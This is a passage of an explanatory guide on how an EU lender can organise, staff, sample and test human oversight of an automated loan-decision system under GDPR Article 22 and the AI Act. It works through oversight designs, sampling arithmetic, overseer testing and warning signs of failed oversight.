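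Banks could easily overestimate how many of the Act's duties they meet by complying with EU financial services law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks the July changes, shows that a bank fulfils the deployer's monitoring duty by complying with that law's governance rules. A similar rule covers most of the provider's quality management system, but excludes risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. Neither rule mentions the duty to appoint competent overseers. The first refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so it may not cover the duty to suspend.

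| Duty | What training oversight contributes | What remains unmet | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a valid exception for solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22(2)) | Evidence of how well the system works | Necessity for the contract, or free consent | Legal analysis, and another route for people who refuse consent |
| Reconsider a refusal on request (GDPR, Article 22(3)) | Grounds that an applicant can understand and dispute | A person who hears her and can change the result | Officers with authority to approve the loan |
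| Explain an individual result (GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86) | An explainable model and a tool that reruns a file | The explanation of this applicant's result | A log of the version used, and staff who can discuss the result |
| Limit errors and discrimination (GDPR safeguards; AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15) | Most of the work | Faults that appear only in use | Monitoring, sampling and complaints |
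| Build a system that people can oversee (AI Act, Article 14) | Alerts, a clear interface, and ways to override and stop | People who can use them | The overseers in the next row |
| Appoint competent overseers (AI Act, Article 26(2)) | Briefings on the model's limits, and perhaps some of the overseers | Authority over live decisions | A rota and a written mandate |
| Monitor the system and suspend it if necessary (AI Act, Article 26(5)) | Alert thresholds and diagnosis of faults | A decision to suspend, and notice to the authorities | A manager on duty |
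| Keep logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Records of each version | Records of live decisions | Automatic logging |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (AI Act, Article 27) | Known risks for each group | How the lender uses the system and handles complaints | An assessment before first use |

The last duty applies to private lenders as well as public bodies. The lender must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which will then have a written account of the lender's human oversight to compare with what the lender actually does.

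### Three designs

At ten minutes per file, reviewing every application would take 208 officers. If the lender simplified its screens and cut the review time to four minutes, the 10,000 files would take about 667 hours a day, or 95 people each spending seven hours a day on files.

This design could take the decisions outside Article 22, provided the officers really decide. That is doubtful with four minutes per application, which is enough to read a form and a score but hardly enough to study three months of bank statements. The lender could be paying 95 people for decisions that still count as solely automated, or that contain more errors than before. It would also still need its training team to look for bias against groups.

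Overseeing only the training requires no reviewers, but the lender would breach Article 22(3) if it ignored even one applicant who asked for human intervention. Once the AI Act's rules start to apply, the lender would also have nobody appointed to oversee the system, override its results or suspend its use when the law requires it.

A layered design keeps the training controls and adds people at particular points. The system holds some refusals until an officer has decided them, for example those near the cut-off, those where the applicant has added a comment, and those most likely to do lasting harm. Officers reconsider any other refusal on request and re-decide a sample of files without seeing the model's answer. Someone is always on duty to respond to alerts, with the power to stop the system. With some assumed volumes, the work might look like this:

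| Layer | Files | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals held for an officer | 300 a day | 10 | 50 |
| Refusals that applicants contest | 60 a day | 30 | 30 |
| Random sample | 600 a week | 10 | 14 |
| Targeted samples | 300 a week | 10 | 7 |
| Person on duty for alerts | – | – | 24 |
| **Total** | | | **125** |

That is about 18 people working seven hours each, compared with 95 for full review. The estimate depends heavily on how many applicants contest a refusal. The table is based on an assumed 2 per cent of the 3,000 people refused each day. If 10 per cent contested, the lender would need about 35 people. This design would take as much work as full review only if about 38 per cent contested, so the lender has no good reason to make objecting difficult.

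Officers don't make most of the decisions in the layered design, so the lender needs a valid exception to Article 22. It wouldn't need one if officers reviewed every application and really decided the outcome.

### What happens to the nurse

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework for assigning oversight roles in a design like this. They define human oversight by its aim of reducing risk, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They divide it into at least three layers: real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they do harm; systemic overseers review many results and retrain or redesign the system; and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations.

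Under this framework, retraining counts as oversight when it responds to a problem that monitoring has revealed, as the lender's team does each month. The framework helps to show what each layer needs from the others, though it isn't an interpretation of the AI Act.

Suppose the nurse applies two weeks after returning to work, before her first full salary arrives. The system should hold refusals of people whose income has fallen and recovered, but its data doesn't yet show that hers has recovered, so the refusal goes out. The letter gives her lower income as the main reason and says she can ask an officer to reconsider. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She sends a letter from her employer, and two days later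 an officer approves the loan.

So far only the nurse has benefited, but the officer records why she reversed the refusal, and the training team notices five reversals for the same reason in a week. The team examines 60 recent decisions about people returning from leave and finds that the model treats anyone in their first month back as if their income were still low. The compliance manager thinks this may be unlawful discrimination, because most of these applicants are women. The person on duty sets the system to hold all such refusals while the team corrects the model. The lender then searches its logs for earlier applicants affected by the same error and offers to reopen their cases, whether or not they complained.

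This arrangement can fail wherever one person hands something over to another. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to software that scores recorded job interviews, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The lender's officers could likewise assume that the training team finds patterns, while the team waits for officers to report them. A written rule would help, such as one requiring the team to investigate whenever officers reverse five decisions for the same reason in a week.

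The person on duty also needs a way to intervene that isn't too disruptive to use. Gaube and colleagues list cost as one factor in whether an intervention is feasible. If her only option were to stop the whole system, the officers could decide about 600 files in their 100 or so hours a day, and more than 9,000 applicants a day would get no answer. She would hesitate, perhaps for too long. If she can hold only the refusals of people returning from leave, that may add 60 files and ten hours of work a day. The lender still needs a way to stop the whole system, but she is much more likely to use the narrower hold in time.

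### How many files to sample

The EDPS accepts that an organisation may have to review a sample if it makes too many decisions to check them all, but warns that harm may already have occurred by the time of the review. A fault that affects 1 per cent of the lender's decisions affects 100 people a day. If officers review the sample weekly, up to 700 people may have received a faulty decision before anyone sees an example.

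The chance that a random sample of 300 files contains at least one instance of that fault is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If a mistake affects 1 per cent of files, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one instance. That chance would be nearly the same if the lender made a million decisions a day, because it depends on the number of files in the sample. But reviewers also have to recognise the mistake. If they recognise only half of the instances, the chance that they notice at least one falls to 78 per cent (1 − 0.995^300), and the lender needs to sample about 600 files to get back to 95 per cent.

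The lender can estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers recognise by having two officers decide the same files separately, which the EDPS describes as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". Suppose each officer finds six mistakes, and three of these are the same. Each has found half of the mistakes the other found, so each probably recognises about half of all mistakes. The true share may be lower, since both officers can miss a mistake that is hard to see.

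Noticing one instance may not be enough either. If the model gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, 600 files will contain about 12 wrong decisions, and the officers could easily dismiss the important one as an ordinary mistake. If they must recognise three instances before anyone suspects a pattern, the lender needs to review about 1,260 files to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching three. Recording the cause of each mistake would help, because two similar cases would then stand out.

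Random sampling is a poor way to find faults that affect only a small group. Suppose 200 of the day's 10,000 applicants have recently returned from leave, and the model gets 10 per cent of their decisions wrong because of one fault. That is 20 people a day, or 0.2 per cent of all decisions. If reviewers recognise half of the wrong decisions they see, a random sample of 600 files gives them a 45 per cent chance of noticing at least one. They would need about 3,000 random files to raise that chance to 95 per cent, but only 60 if the lender drew the files solely from people returning from leave.

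If a fault affects one decision in 5,000 and isn't confined to any known group, reviewers would need to check about 15,000 random files, or 2,500 hours of work, even if they recognised every instance. The lender should look for such faults where they are more likely, such as in files with missing data or from a new comparison website. It still needs the random sample for faults that nobody has thought of.

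The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is less certain, and using the results to update the system and train its operators. The release of a new model version is an obvious time to sample more heavily. If officers reviewed 600 files that day instead of over the following week, they would need 100 hours that day, but they could discover a common fault after it had affected 100 people rather than 700.

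### Testing the overseers

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check whether human oversight meets the law. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the lender's officers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether the officers find and correct wrong results. Checklists take little effort, but a lender can complete one even if its oversight doesn't work. Empirical tests provide better evidence, but they require time and expertise, and their results may not apply to other workplaces.

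Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests. The lender could use a checklist for requirements that are either met or not, such as a written mandate for the person on duty, and test the abilities that matter most. For example, it could test officers who reconsider refusals on 50 wrongful refusals and 200 correct ones, and require them to overturn at least 35 of the wrongful refusals and uphold at least 190 of the correct ones.

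The lender should also test its stop procedure. It could send the person on duty a simulated alert one Sunday night and time how long she takes to hold the affected refusals. The system sends about 125 refusals an hour, so a 40-minute delay could mean more than 80 letters go out. If she has to phone a director who doesn't answer, the lender has found a problem that a checklist would not have revealed.

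The lender needs to set these pass marks before it runs the tests. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). It's unclear how often a company should repeat the tests, but repeating them after a major change to the model or the team would be sensible.

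Passing once doesn't mean officers will stay alert. The EDPS says that security staff who screen X-ray images sometimes see a fictional threat among the real images, and get immediate feedback on whether they spotted it. The lender could plant fictional files in its officers' queues in the same way, as long as it makes sure no real applicant gets a letter as a result.

### Who holds the evidence

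A lender that bought its model may think that compliance evidence is the vendor's job. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, describes this as a common misconception. The vendor can't document what happens at the lender, so a regulator would have to ask both companies:

| Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results | Provider, for ten years after release |
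| Quality management procedures | Provider, for the same ten years |
| Instructions for use, including accuracy and oversight measures | Provider writes them, deployer keeps a copy |
| Automatic logs | Whoever controls them, for at least six months |
| Overseers' names, training, mandates and hours on duty | Deployer |
| Results of planted files and stop tests | Deployer |
| Samples, alerts and what people did about them | Deployer |
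| Contested refusals, with outcomes and reasons | Deployer |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployer |

If the lender kept logs for only six months and commissioned an audit once a year, the auditor would find no logs for the first half of the year. The lender should keep logs for as long as applicants can realistically bring claims, within data protection law's limits on storing personal data.

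The provider has to give its technical documentation to the authorities on request, but the Act doesn't give customers a similar right. It also requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider and the companies that supply its components, but not between the provider and a deployer. A lender that buys its model therefore needs to negotiate:

- test results for each version, on applicants like its own and for the groups it cares about
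- notice before any change to the model, and the option of staying on the old version while it tests the new one
- logs that show the version, the inputs and the score for every decision
- a way to override results, hold a class of refusals and stop the system without waiting for the vendor
- reasons for each result, and a tool that reruns a file with one fact changed
- access for the lender's auditor, and deadlines for the vendor to investigate and correct faults
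- help with regulators' requests, including after the contract ends.

The vendor may be unable to supply some of this if it built the system on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They found that a system provider can struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, which makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. Their example is recruitment, but a lender would have the same difficulty. Before signing, the lender should ask the vendor which of these promises depend on another company.

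### Signs of failure

The lender can have all these documents and still have poor oversight. One warning sign is an override rate close to zero. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. High agreement is most suspicious among contested refusals, because applicants think these decisions are wrong. If officers reverse only 3 of the 1,800 contested refusals in a month, the manager should immediately test the officers with planted files.

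She should also compare review times with the length of the files. An officer who closes a file with 12 pages of bank statements in 25 seconds has not read it. She should look at the shortest tenth of reviews, because a few very long ones can raise the average and hide the problem. Officers often rush because they have a target to meet. According to the EDPS, staff who were supposed to validate Robodebt's notices often processed them without proper review, partly because management rewarded volume over accuracy.

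A specification can become outdated without anyone noticing. If the lender has launched a new type of loan since the last revision, the training team is either working without instructions for that loan or making up its own. Audits also become outdated. A lender that retrains monthly and commissions one audit a year audits only one version in twelve. The manager can check whether the audit covered the version in use by comparing the version number in the audit report with the one in yesterday's logs. She probably can't afford a full audit every month, but each new version should at least pass some of the audit's tests before release.

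The most serious sign is an overseer who can't stop anything. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised on the algorithm but had no power to change how Ofqual applied it, according to the EDPS. Other overseers have authority only on paper. Advisers in Poland's employment service had the formal power to override a system that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. The compliance manager should therefore ask the people on duty when one of them last held back a refusal or stopped the system, whose permission they needed, and how their manager reacted.
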